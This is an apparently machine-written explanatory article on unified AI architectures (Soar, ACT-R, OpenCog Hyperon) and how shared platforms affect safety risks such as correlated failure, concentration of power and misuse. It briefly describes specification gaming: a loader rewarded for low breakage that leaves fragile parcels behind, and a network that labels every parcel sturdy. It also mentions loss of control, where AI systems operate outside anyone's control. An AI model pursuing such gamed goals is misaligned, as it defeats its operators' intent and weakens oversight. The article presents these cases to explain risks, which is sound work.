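# Unified architectures and shared platforms for general AI, and their effect on safety

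## What a unified architecture is, and what it means to share one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks people can, though definitions vary. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model, Astra, might already qualify or come close. Musser quotes two researchers who disagree about the term in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. One dates AGI to the first large language models (neural networks that developers train to predict text, and then usually to follow instructions and reason). The other thinks today's systems need far too much data and computing power to count as AGI.

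A unified architecture is a single design in which several AI methods, such as logic, learning and search, work on the same task and share information. It is one proposed route to general AI. Its advocates often offer it as a shared platform, meaning software, a model or a service that many separate groups use as the base for their own AI systems. Other researchers argue that one large trained network with tools attached makes such designs unnecessary. The dispute matters for safety as well as ability, because a shared base affects what can go wrong in each system built on it and how many of those systems go wrong together.

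### Logic, learning and search on one small task

Suppose an agent has to load parcels into a van. It must learn to tell which parcels have fragile contents, using photographs of past parcels labelled fragile or not fragile. It must obey one rule, that nothing may rest on a fragile parcel, which in logical notation is "for all x and y, Fragile(x) → ¬On(y, x)". It must also search for a loading order that gets everything in.

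A loader has four parcels to put in a van: books, tools, a vase and a lamp. The van floor has room for two, stacks can be two high, and the loader cannot move a parcel once it is in. Everything fits only if the books and tools go on the floor and the vase and lamp go on top of them. Eight of the 24 possible loading orders allow this.

Working logistics models have similar rules. *A branch-and-cut algorithm for vehicle routing problems with three-dimensional loading constraints* (2024) forbids placing a sturdy item on a fragile one but allows one fragile item on another. In a container-loading test from *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026), every box must support the total weight stacked above it, and a plan that breaks any constraint scores zero.

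Learning lets the agent label a photograph of a parcel "fragile". Nobody can write down a complete description of what fragile parcels look like, but a neural network can learn the pattern from labelled examples and apply it to a crumpled box that was not among them. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that data-driven methods can generalise in this way from partial and noisy information, but often lack explicit reasoning. That becomes a problem when the agent has to follow the rule against putting things on fragile parcels. An engineer could train a network to load vans and penalise it each time it breaks the rule. But *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty permits trade-offs, so the trained network may still crush a vase, perhaps to make room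 for one more parcel.

Logic can enforce the rule. A checker that stores it as an explicit statement rejects every plan, for every van, that puts something on a parcel marked fragile, and a person can read and change the statement. Logic works poorly for whatever the statement leaves out. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists dependence on precisely defined symbols and difficulty with ambiguity among the main limits of purely symbolic systems, which work only on explicit statements, rules or programs. For example, the rule doesn't determine whether Fragile(x) is true of a damp box with half a label.

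Search works through the alternatives. Modern solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which, as Marra and colleagues point out, no human can do. The main difficulty is the number of possibilities. Four parcels can be ordered in 24 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Pallet loading is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every case. In *Solving Pallet loading Problem with Real-World Constraints*, Švaco, Šuligoj and colleagues (2023) used branch and bound, which builds plans piece by piece and drops a partial plan once it cannot lead to anything better than the best plan so far. They also considered only a promising subset of positions for each item, which keeps the computation manageable but risks missing a better arrangement. Learning can also narrow a search. In the Go program AlphaGo, neural networks guided the search towards promising moves.

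The obvious approach is to chain the three, so that a network labels each parcel, a search program proposes orders, and a checker rejects the illegal ones. A system that combines trained neural networks with symbolic methods like this is called neural-symbolic (or neurosymbolic), although *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (2025) notes that people use the term for many different kinds of combination, and reserves it for a principled integration of learning with logical reasoning. A unified architecture also requires information to travel in both directions. If the search finds no legal order, for instance, the system might re-examine the parcel whose label was least certain.

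Combining the methods also creates a way to fail that none of them has alone. Suppose the network marks the vase as sturdy. The plan puts the tools on top of it, the checker finds no violation, and the vase breaks. Training can push a system towards this error. If the agent had no labelled photographs and was trained only to make its loads obey the rule, it could do so perfectly by marking every parcel sturdy. Marra and colleagues describe the same problem with images of handwritten digits. If the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third, a network can read every image as zero. They also cite a driving example. A car must stop for both red lights and pedestrians, so the model may come to represent pedestrians as red lights. This does no harm until someone reuses the model in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

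So logic's guarantee holds only if the network attaches the intended meaning to each symbol. *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025) is even more pessimistic about systems that work from images. It argues that noisy input breaks the symbolic parts, the neural parts dominate, and the logic ends up only filtering their output.

### Newell's programme and the hope for a common base

The case for putting everything into one system is older than any of these techniques in their present form, and it began as a criticism of psychology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, wrote *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1972) as a commentary on a set of papers by leading experimental psychologists. He admired the papers, but he listed 59 phenomena that psychologists had discovered and 24 either-or questions they were trying to settle, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel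 processing. He thought another thirty years of equally good experiments would lengthen both lists without producing a theory of the mind.

Newell thought part of the problem was that psychologists described memories and basic operations but left out the control structure, which determines which operation happens when. He compared this to knowing only the names of a programming language's operations, such as addition or sine, which isn't enough to tell which sequences of them are possible. Without the control structure, a theorist could always invent a new account of how people did any given task, so no dispute ever had to end.

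Newell proposed three remedies, which researchers could combine. They could build complete models that carry out the experimental task. They could take one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could write a single program that takes the instructions for many different experiments and performs each one. Newell did not think AI had the same problem. He wrote that new AI programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more.

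The proposal for one program grew into Newell's 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), the programme of a symposium in Newell's honour, quotes the book's central idea of "a single system of mechanisms" that together produce the full range of human thought. Newell's example was Soar, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support every kind of thinking, with knowledge added for each task. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (1992), his summary of the book, Newell applied Soar to tasks as different as typing, logic puzzles and understanding sentences. He presented it as an example, not the only candidate, and held that there must be multiple attempts. Newell was arguing for integration within each system, and his argument does not establish that everyone should use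 the same one.

Critics also doubted the integration. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Problem spaces, language and connectionism* (1992), proposed instead that human cognition consists of many distinct modules, only a few of which work like Soar, and suggested language learning as a strong candidate for a separate module. *Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objected that Newell had not addressed the problems that psychology's grand theories of the 1930s ran into. It also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A theory written as a program has to settle thousands of details just to run, and it can be hard to tell which of them are claims about the mind.

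Researchers later sought common ground in more than one way. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", a statement of what researchers in AI, cognitive science, neuroscience and robotics could already agree on. According to USC ICT's *2017 Symposium* (2017), they expected colleagues to dispute parts of it and left out whatever lacked a consensus. The people who adopted the term AGI wanted working software. Musser describes them as an unfashionable group who kept working through the lean years of the 1990s, and quotes one of them, Ben Goertzel, recalling that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase". Goertzel went on to lead OpenCog, an open-source project meant to give many groups a common base to build on.

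### Four things people call a platform

The standard model and OpenCog are different kinds of thing, and there are at least two other kinds. Suppose a delivery firm wants to build on someone else's parcel loader.

The firm might receive only a design, which describes the parts and how they pass information. Its engineers then write their own code and train their own network, so they inherit any mistake in the design but mostly avoid the original programming errors. Nobody can withdraw a published design, and a correction helps the firm only if somebody there reads it and rewrites the software.

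Or the firm might receive a programming language or library, working code that it can use to state its own rules and train its own network. One example is Pyro, which Marra and colleagues mention as infrastructure for computing with probabilities. A bug in a shared solver is now present in every warehouse that uses it, and one repair removes it wherever people install the update. What each loader has learned stays local, since one firm will have trained on glassware and another on car parts.

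A trained model includes a learned judgement of what counts as fragile, along with any mistakes in that judgement. Access to such a model can save a firm a lot of money. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading general-purpose model at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters, the firm can also study it, adapt it and keep customers' data on its own machines. But the developer can never recall the copies or make anyone install a fix, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than they could with a closed model.

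Finally, the firm might send its photographs to a service and get a loading plan back, while the operator keeps the model. The operator can fix a flaw for every customer at once, watch for misuse and cut off abusers. But it also controls the price and who may use the loader, and an outage stops every customer's vans at the same time.

The difference between a shared model and a shared service is one of degree. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with their weights, data and code and no restrictions. Partway along are services that let customers retrain a hosted model for their own needs without holding a copy. Arguments about "the platform" go wrong when they shift from one level of access to another. For example, "anyone can inspect it" is a fair argument for an open library, but not for a service whose code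 stays on the operator's machines.

### The parts of a risk profile

The risk profile of a system, or of a way of building systems, describes which harms are likely, how large they could be, and whether they would affect one system or many at once. Published lists group risks differently. Bengio and colleagues sort them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, while the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has five areas, ranging from crime to catastrophe, and describes a general shift from isolated problems to systemic ones. Five somewhat different headings are useful for comparing architectures and platforms.

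Accidents and misaligned goals both involve harm that nobody intended. A loader that mistakes a vase for a box of books causes an accident. A loader has a misaligned goal if it competently pursues something its makers did not want. For example, a loader rewarded in training for a low breakage rate might leave fragile parcels on the dock. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

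Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with a system that works as designed, for example in fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development.

Racing means that developers cut back on safety work because rivals are moving fast. Bengio and colleagues note that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of managing risk. A shared platform might reduce the reward for being first, but it might also bring in more competitors, so its overall effect on racing is not obvious.

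Concentration of power is the danger that whoever controls the most capable systems, or the base that everyone else depends on, gains undue control over other people. Releasing model weights openly reduces this danger but makes misuse harder to prevent.

Correlated failure is the failure of many systems together because they share a component or a weakness. Suppose each of a hundred warehouses has a 1% chance of misjudging a new kind of packaging, so that on average one warehouse errs. If each has its own model and the errors are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one errs and practically no chance that all do. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that none errs and a 1% chance that all do. The average is the same in both cases, but the shared model could cause breakages in every warehouse on the same day.

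Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* warns that if many AI tools rely on the same algorithms or components, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, some people could get a bad result from every tool they encounter. Using separate suppliers reduces this risk less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models and found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Shared architectures and providers contributed to the overlap, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their architectures differed.

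### Where people disagree

Two questions divide the field. The first is whether people should combine methods by design. Supporters say a combined system can enforce rules instead of just tending to follow them. They also hope that a network with built-in logical knowledge could be smaller and need less data, which Marra and colleagues call a research hypothesis. Sceptics answer that a large network learns most of what it needs from text and can call on other programs for the rest. For this reason, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, sees language as the way to ever broader ability. The two camps are closer than they sound, since today's leading language models already use solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers. They disagree about whether engineers should determine in advance how the pieces connect, or whether a trained network should do so as it works on each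 task.

The other question is whether the base should be shared. Sharing lets more people find flaws and saves them from starting from nothing. It can also spread those flaws, and some forms of sharing can't be undone. A view about combining methods doesn't settle this question, since a company can keep a combined architecture to itself or give away the weights of a single undivided network.

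## Cognitive architectures with fixed parts: Soar and ACT-R

Newell's proposal for one program that could do every task led to Soar, which he built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the early 1980s. The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, later working with Christian Lebiere. Both groups hold that a mind has a small fixed structure and that everything else is knowledge. On this view, a person uses the same few memory stores and the same short processing cycle to speak French, play chess and load a van, but draws on different facts and skills for each. Laird (2022) writes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that complex thought comes from sequences of these cycles, with no extra modules for planning or language.

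Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, put the claim more boldly, arguing that intelligence is nothing but a great many small pieces of knowledge, which a person picks up and refines one by one. His example was recursive programming, in which a programmer defines a function in terms of itself (the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1). Many students find this mysterious. Anderson's group simulated how people write recursive programs, which took about 500 if-then rules. They also built tutoring software around such rules and tracked students' use of each one. Students improved at each rule gradually, along a simple learning curve, which one would not expect if the skill came in a single flash of insight.

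A fixed structure also addresses Newell's complaint that psychologists could invent a new control structure for every experiment. Someone who models a task in Soar or ACT-R is supposed to add knowledge without changing the architecture.

### One cycle of Soar, and what happens when knowledge runs out

Soar's working memory holds the current situation as a network of short statements, such as (parcel 3, contents, vase) and (parcel 3, fragile, yes). Its procedural memory holds if-then rules, which supply reasons for or against operators. An operator is a possible physical or mental action, such as "Put the vase on the floor." Some rules propose an operator, others evaluate it, and others carry it out. In many other rule-based programs, choosing a rule means choosing an action.

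Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, divides the cycle into five phases. For the parcel loader from the previous section, starting with an empty van, they would go like this:

1. Data from the sensors enter working memory. Soar has no built-in way to learn perceptual categories, so a separate neural network has to supply the label "fragile".
2. Every rule that matches the situation fires, in parallel. One rule counts four waiting parcels and four free places, two on the floor and two above them, and records that there is no place to spare. Others propose operators. There is nothing to stack on yet, so there are four operators, one for putting each parcel on the floor. Evaluation rules then add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, or that Soar should reject one.
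3. When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select a single operator.
4. The rules for applying that operator fire, and create a command for the robot arm.
5. Soar sends the command to the arm, and the cycle begins again.

Laird puts the limit for real-time behaviour at about 50 milliseconds per cycle and reports that Soar stays within it even with millions of items in long-term memory.

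The ban on stacking things on fragile parcels can be a rule that rejects any operator that would do so. Soar can also learn from rewards by adjusting numerical preferences, but these affect a choice only when the other preferences have not settled it. So the loader will not put the tools on the vase, however much reward it gets for a full van, provided the vase is labelled as fragile.

A new loader has four operators but no rules for choosing which parcel to load first. Soar treats this as an impasse. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when Soar has selected an operator such as "load the van" but has no rule for carrying it out directly. In each case Soar creates a substate (called a subgoal in older papers), a temporary workspace for finding the missing knowledge. The substate runs the same decision cycle and can have impasses of its own. Soar plans inside these substates,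 so it needs no planning module.

In this substate, the loader imagines putting the vase on the floor. Nothing can go on top of the vase, so two places remain for three parcels, and the loader rejects the operator. Soar learns from this result through a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the rejection and finds the facts in the original situation that they depended on, which are that the parcel was fragile and that there was no place to spare. The parcel's colour and the word "vase" played no part. The result is a new rule: if there is no place to spare and parcel x is fragile, reject putting x on the floor.

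Soar adds the rule to procedural memory immediately, so the rule also eliminates the lamp without any simulation. The loader then looks further ahead and finds that it can fill the van by starting with either the books or the tools, so it marks the two as equally good and picks one at random.

Say it picks the books. Each of the three remaining parcels could now go on the floor or on the books. The new rule eliminates putting the vase or the lamp on the floor. Another look ahead eliminates putting the tools on the books, because both fragile parcels would then have to go on the floor. The remaining choices all work. When the next van of this kind arrives, the learned rules fire at once and the loader doesn't have to repeat the search. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) compares this ability to learn rules with a program updating its own source code.

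Laird says that the current version of chunking guarantees that a new rule is correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. But if the loader reasoned from a false belief about what counts as fragile, the new rule preserves the mistake and skips the reasoning in which someone might have spotted it. Chunking also does not apply to decisions that relied on numerical preferences, because those decisions might come out differently next time. Unless a substate brings in something from outside, such as a person's advice, chunking mostly speeds up reasoning the agent could already do.

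### Memory and choice in ACT-R

ACT-R has a similar layout, but its designers mainly wanted to predict what people do, including how long they take and what they forget. Its working memory is a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small bundle of facts. (ACT-R researchers call this bundle a chunk, a word Soar researchers use for a learned rule.) Only one rule fires at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. Because the buffers hold so little, an ACT-R model constantly has to fetch facts from long-term memory, and the fetch can fail.

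Whether it succeeds depends on the fact's activation. The course page *KT Learning Lab 5* gives the equation for the part that comes from past use:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Each t is the time since one of the n occasions when the person met or used the fact, and d sets how fast memories decay. The chance of recalling the fact is 1 / (1 + e^((τ − B)/s)), where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of noise. *Activation of Chunks and Base-Level Learning* (2020), notes on the ACT-R tutorial, recommends d = 0.5 for most tasks and uses τ = −2 and s = 0.5 in an example.

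Suppose a warehouse worker has used the fact "blue crates hold glass" 4, 25 and 100 seconds ago. With d = 0.5, the three terms are 1/2, 1/5 and 1/10. They add up to 0.8, so B = ln 0.8 = −0.22, and the chance of recall is about 97%. If the worker doesn't use the fact for another hour, B falls to −3.00 and the chance falls to 12%.

Context can make a fact easier to recall. Each cue in the current situation raises the fact's activation by the cue's share of attention multiplied by the strength of its link to the fact. The cues divide a fixed total of attention equally, as *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If that total is 1 and the worker has two cues in mind, one with a link of strength 1.5 and one with no link, activation rises by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. After the idle hour, this would raise the chance of recall from 12% to about 38%.

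Anderson chose this form because, he argued, activation should track the odds that a person will need a memory, given how they have used it and the current context. He cited Schooler's study of *New York Times* headlines, in which the word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing on a given day but a 75% chance if "virus" was in the headlines too. The odds also fell with the time since the word last appeared, and the two effects added together on a logarithmic scale. When Schooler asked people to complete fragments of words, context and elapsed time combined in the same way. These results are good evidence for the general shape of the theory, but the exact equation is less certain. Tehranchi, Oury and Ritter used ACT-R to model people learning a spreadsheet task with 14 parts. The model matched people's improvement over the first four trials, but the researchers had to change its forgetting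 equation to get sensible predictions about what people would retain.

When several rules match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility, a number it learns from experience. According to the course page *Introduction to ACT R*, when a reward R arrives, each rule that fired recently has its utility U updated as follows:

U ← U + a(R − Δt − U)

Here a is the learning rate and Δt is the time between the rule firing and the reward. Suppose the worker can identify a parcel by reading its label, which earns a reward of 10 after 2 seconds, or by opening the box, which earns the same reward after 6 seconds. The rule for each method starts with a utility of 0, and a is 0.2. After one reward each, reading the label has a utility of 0.2 × (10 − 2 − 0) = 1.6, and opening the box has 0.8. After ten rewards each, the utilities are about 7.1 and 3.6, approaching limits of 8 and 4, so the model comes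 to prefer the quicker method.

The same course page lists an older formula, in which utility was the chance of success times the value of the goal, minus the time taken. It also says that no strong theory or evidence favours any particular learning method here. So researchers still revise the structure, even though it is fixed for the agent.

ACT-R also makes new rules, by merging two that fire in succession. A merged rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to recreate it several times before it can be chosen over the originals. Soar uses a new rule straight away. People seem to be more like ACT-R. Laird notes that his colleagues had to modify Soar to require repeated learning when they wanted to match human practice closely.

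### What the architectures agree on

In 2017, Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind", now called the Common Model of Cognition, to describe what Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's own architecture, Sigma, have in common. The model has five components: perception, movement, working memory, procedural memory for skills, and declarative memory for facts and experiences. Learning changes what the memories contain but never adds or rewires a component. Each cycle selects one action and takes about 50 milliseconds in a person. Agents learn by adjusting the utility of existing skills and by combining steps into new skills.

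Soar and ACT-R also separate an agent's knowledge from the numbers that the architecture keeps about that knowledge, such as activation and utility. The agent's rules cannot read or set these numbers and can affect them only indirectly, for example by rehearsing a fact.

The three founders left some questions open. For instance, there is no consensus on whether the basic unit of skill is one rule, as in ACT-R, or a group of rules, as in Soar.

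The architectures agree partly because their designers borrowed from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the Common Model than independent discovery would be. Anderson took the idea of if-then rules from Newell, and Soar's designers took activation from ACT-R. However, *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Common Model as validated by large-scale brain data.

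The Common Model is also a design, not runnable software. Laird found that programs cannot be converted automatically between Soar and ACT-R, even though the two architectures are so similar. ACT-R models keep intermediate results in long-term memory because the buffers are small, while Soar agents keep them in working memory, so anyone translating a program has to rethink it around that difference.

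### Results in psychology, simulation and robotics

ACT-R's best-known results are detailed predictions of how long people take to do a task. In one study, Anderson's group recorded how long students looked at each symbol of equations such as x + 4 + 3 = 13. The first three symbols took about 400 milliseconds each. In the model, 300 of these were for seeing the symbol and 100 were for one rule to fire. The 3 before the equals sign took about 550, because the model needed two rules and had to recall that 4 + 3 = 7. Most psychological theories are far less specific. However, the modellers chose the rules, and when students passed over the equals sign more quickly than the model predicted, the modellers suggested that some had skipped it. A good fit to one task is also weaker evidence for the model than a good fit to many tasks with the same parameters.

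The tutoring software is a more practical test, since it could have failed to help students. Anderson reported that it tripled their rate of learning. Soar has also been used to model a psychological test in which people see three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and must find a fourth that goes with all of them. The model's performance accounted for 98% of the variation in how hard people found the problems. Researchers still use these architectures. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026), for example, applies ACT-R to language understanding.

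Soar's largest success in simulation was TacAir-Soar, built between 1992 and 1997 to play the pilots in military training exercises. It had more than 8,000 rules and could fly all the US tactical air missions for fixed-wing aircraft, change plans in flight and communicate in standard military language.

Soar agents have also controlled more than 20 real robots, and some agents have run for 30 days without interruption. The most versatile is Rosie, which learns tasks from a person's instructions in restricted English. Rosie has learned the goals, legal moves and special vocabulary of over 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku and tic-tac-toe. It has also learned to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire. It usually needs only one lesson, whereas a neural network trained from scratch would need many examples.

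### Who writes the knowledge

The main objection to these systems is that people have to write most of the systems' knowledge. Anderson cited estimates that competence takes thousands of rules in mathematics and tens of thousands in a language. When Laird described Soar in 2022, the largest system built with it was still TacAir-Soar, which was finished 25 years earlier. Learning doesn't remove the problem, since chunking depends on reasoning with existing rules, and a taught agent needs enough knowledge to understand the lesson.

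Laird largely concedes this. He rated Soar on fifteen abilities that a human-like agent should have and gave it eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no", though he said a harsher judge would mark many of the "yes" ratings as partial. One "no" was for common sense. He thought the biggest gap was that Soar cannot "bootstrap" itself from a basic stock of knowledge into a broadly capable agent. Even Rosie gets stuck without close human guidance. Laird left open whether Soar lacks common sense because nobody has put it in, in which case a better supply of knowledge would be enough, or because its memories and learning methods are the wrong kind for it.

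Soar researchers have long looked for a source of this knowledge. Scott Huffman and Laird's *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, from 1995, described Rosie's predecessor, which learned procedures from a human teacher. The newer idea is to get the knowledge from a language model, which has learned a great deal of common sense from text.

An impasse is an obvious place to do this, because the agent's own knowledge has run out. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that recommends products. When it reaches an impasse, it sends a description of the situation to a language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. A parcel loader built this way could ask once whether a box marked "live plants" can bear weight, then apply the resulting rule without asking again, even if the answer was wrong. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes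 a planned safeguard in which a Soar agent compares the language model's answers with its own knowledge of its surroundings before the robot acts. The researchers had done little of that integration when they wrote the paper.

Others have also combined ACT-R with language models. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) summarises a system by Bajaj and colleagues in which a language model turns ordinary text into structured facts that ACT-R can reason with. It also describes how Wu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, training a system built on the language model Llama 2 to reproduce ACT-R's decisions.

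Ganeriwala and colleagues used ChatGPT to attempt the conversion between Soar and ACT-R that Laird said could not be automatic. They tried to translate a counting program six times in each direction. The initial syntax error rate was 67% from ACT-R to Soar and 72% from Soar to ACT-R. All the translations worked after two rounds of correction, but experts had to diagnose the faults and rewrite the prompts. Counting is a very simple task, though the models (versions 3.5 and 4o) were also old by the time the paper came out.

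Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the more substantial experiment in *NL2GenSym*, with 100 water-jug puzzles such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre and a 5-litre jug. One language model reads each puzzle in plain English and writes Soar rules for it, using a library of Soar documentation and examples. Soar runs the rules, a second language model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements, and the process repeats.

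Without an example to copy, the language models never produced working rules. With one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 55% of the puzzles and Qwen on 66%. The full system reached 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, and 91% with Qwen. The researchers' handwritten rules solved 84%. The generated rules also needed far fewer decision cycles, averaging 14 to 16 compared with about 27,000 for the handwritten rules. The minimum was about 8.

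These figures are weak evidence that the full system outperforms human programmers, because Yuan and colleagues deliberately kept the handwritten rules basic. On the 30 hardest puzzles, the handwritten rules solved 14 and the full system solved 23 or 26. On the other 70, the handwritten rules solved everything and the full system missed 5 to 7. The process also started from the handwritten rules, and the library included water-jug examples from Soar's own website. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can improve on a simple Soar program for a familiar puzzle, but not that it can supply knowledge for a new field.

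Yuan and colleagues conclude that a good architecture can matter more than the size of the model. Their tests suggest that much of the benefit came from the feedback. When they removed the second language model, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points and the rules became about as inefficient as the handwritten ones. But running a program, reading the errors and trying again works in any programming language. Every method they compared had to produce Soar rules, so the experiment cannot show whether Soar itself helped. Testing that would require a comparison with a language model that is free to write a short search program in ordinary code, which can find the shortest solution to any of these puzzles.

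## Many methods working on one store of knowledge: OpenCog and Hyperon

Soar and ACT-R rely mainly on if-then rules. Ben Goertzel believes that no single method, whether rules, logic or a neural network, will be enough for AGI. In his designs, many methods read from and write to the same memory, so each can build on the others' partial results.

*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces OpenCog back to Webmind, a late-1990s attempt to run pattern-recognising agents across the internet. Webmind's successor was the Novamente Cognition Engine, and in 2008 the team released large parts of Novamente as the open-source project OpenCog. OpenCog proved hard to use and scale up, so around 2020 its developers started planning a near-total rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon.

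Hyperon is a platform made up mainly of a memory and a programming language, which other groups can use for their own designs. PRIMUS is Goertzel's own design for a mind that runs on Hyperon. OmegaClaw, from 2026, is a much simpler agent that people can already install and talk to.

### Why several methods?

Goertzel was put off AI in the late 1970s because researchers seemed to be writing rules by hand, and he thought it absurd to enter all of human knowledge that way. He then tried to build self-organising systems, but found it immensely hard to get them to do anything.

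Goertzel came to think that a mind needs several kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and sensory impressions, and that each kind suits a different way of learning. Each method eventually has more possibilities than it can search, but the methods tend to get stuck at different points. A logic program that can't finish a proof may need only one new concept, which a clustering program could supply. He calls this mutual help cognitive synergy.

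*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) defines cognitive synergy in terms of processes getting stuck. A process is stuck when it can't identify, with confidence, a step that would bring the system much closer to its goals. Two processes have synergy to the extent that exactly one of them is stuck at a time. Suppose the parcel loader has 100 difficult decisions to make. Only logic is stuck on 30 of them, only program search on 25, both on 10 and neither on 35. The synergy is 55%, ignoring degrees of being stuck, which the full measure includes. If both methods always got stuck on the same decisions, the synergy would be zero.

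A high score doesn't show that the methods work together, though. Two programs that never exchanged any information could also score 55%, and an engineer could get the benefit by running the second whenever the first failed. Goertzel's stronger claim is about cost. He conjectures that when two methods have synergy, this will often be true:

cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it by the other method + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on alone

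The two methods would have to fail in different situations but be similar enough to use each other's partial results. Goertzel admitted that his arguments for synergy in his system were somewhat "hand-wavy". For instance, he thought two of his ways of forming new concepts would clearly help each other, but nobody had tested this systematically.

Alexey Potapov, one of Hyperon's main developers, uses chess to explain why it isn't enough for a language model to call other programs as tools. A language model can hand a game to the game-playing program MuZero. But if the user wants to win by checkmating with a rook, the language model can't pass on that goal, and MuZero couldn't act on it without being modified. Potapov concludes that the parts need a shared representation of the game. This example was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, since a current language model could write its own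 search program that includes the rook condition. Goertzel and colleagues also described proving groundbreaking theorems as a challenge for language models, which have since proved some. Potapov's point still holds for tools that the language model can't change or replace.

### The Atomspace and MeTTa

Hyperon's shared memory, the Atomspace, is a graph. Its nodes stand for things and its links for statements about them, and developers call both Atoms. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and also point to other links. So the loader can store "the vase is fragile" as one link and "photograph 12 is evidence for that" as a second link pointing to the first. Atoms can also have types. If a type specifies that "on" relates two parcels, a type checker can reject "the vase is on Tuesday".

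MeTTa is Hyperon's programming language, and its programs are themselves Atoms. Here are three lines for the parcel loader:

```
(= (can-bear-weight $x) (and (rigid $x) (flat-top $x)))
(= (rigid books) True)
(= (flat-top books) True)
```

The first line means that a parcel can bear weight if it is rigid and has a flat top. To evaluate `(can-bear-weight books)`, MeTTa searches the Atomspace for an equation whose left side matches. It finds the first line and replaces `$x` with `books`, which leaves two smaller expressions to evaluate. Each matches a stored fact, so the answer is True.

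If someone asks about a crate that the Atomspace has no facts about, MeTTa returns `(and (rigid crate) (flat-top crate))` rather than False, because it can't evaluate the query any further. This unfinished expression shows which two facts are missing, and another method, such as a neural network that examines photographs, might be able to supply them. MeTTa can also work backwards from `(can-bear-weight $x)`, where the parcel is left blank, to find that `books` is a solution.

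Hyperon represents the neural network in the Atomspace as a "grounded" Atom, a wrapper around code written in another language. MeTTa programs can run the network but can't examine its contents the way they can examine an equation.

A MeTTa program can add and remove Atoms, including its own instructions, which is useful for a system meant to improve itself. But the rule against stacking things on fragile parcels is also an Atom, so a faulty process could delete it unless the designers protect it.

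MeTTa is so flexible that it can be hard to use safely. Adam Vandervorst, another of Hyperon's developers, describes a programmer who used a comma to mean a pair. Someone then changed the matching function so that a comma meant a query with several parts, and the programmer's code stopped working. Goertzel explained in *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) that he wanted most people to program in more specialised languages built on top of MeTTa.

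Methods that share a memory also have to agree on what its contents mean. If the image network writes 0.9 next to "vase" to mean that the vase is probably fragile, and another process reads the number as a measure of importance, the shared memory spreads a mistake. *ActPC-Chem* (2024) describes a common interpretation of probabilities across all the components as a good start, but not enough. It also proposes a common mathematical language for them, but only as a working hypothesis.

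OpenCog was also much slower than ordinary neural-network software, which made the two awkward to combine. Hyperon's developers have since built MORK, a faster engine for the Atomspace. In DefiLlama's interview *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel says developers can now build systems that "share intermediate cognitive state, not just pass API calls around" (an API call is a request from one program to another).

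### Reasoning with uncertain beliefs

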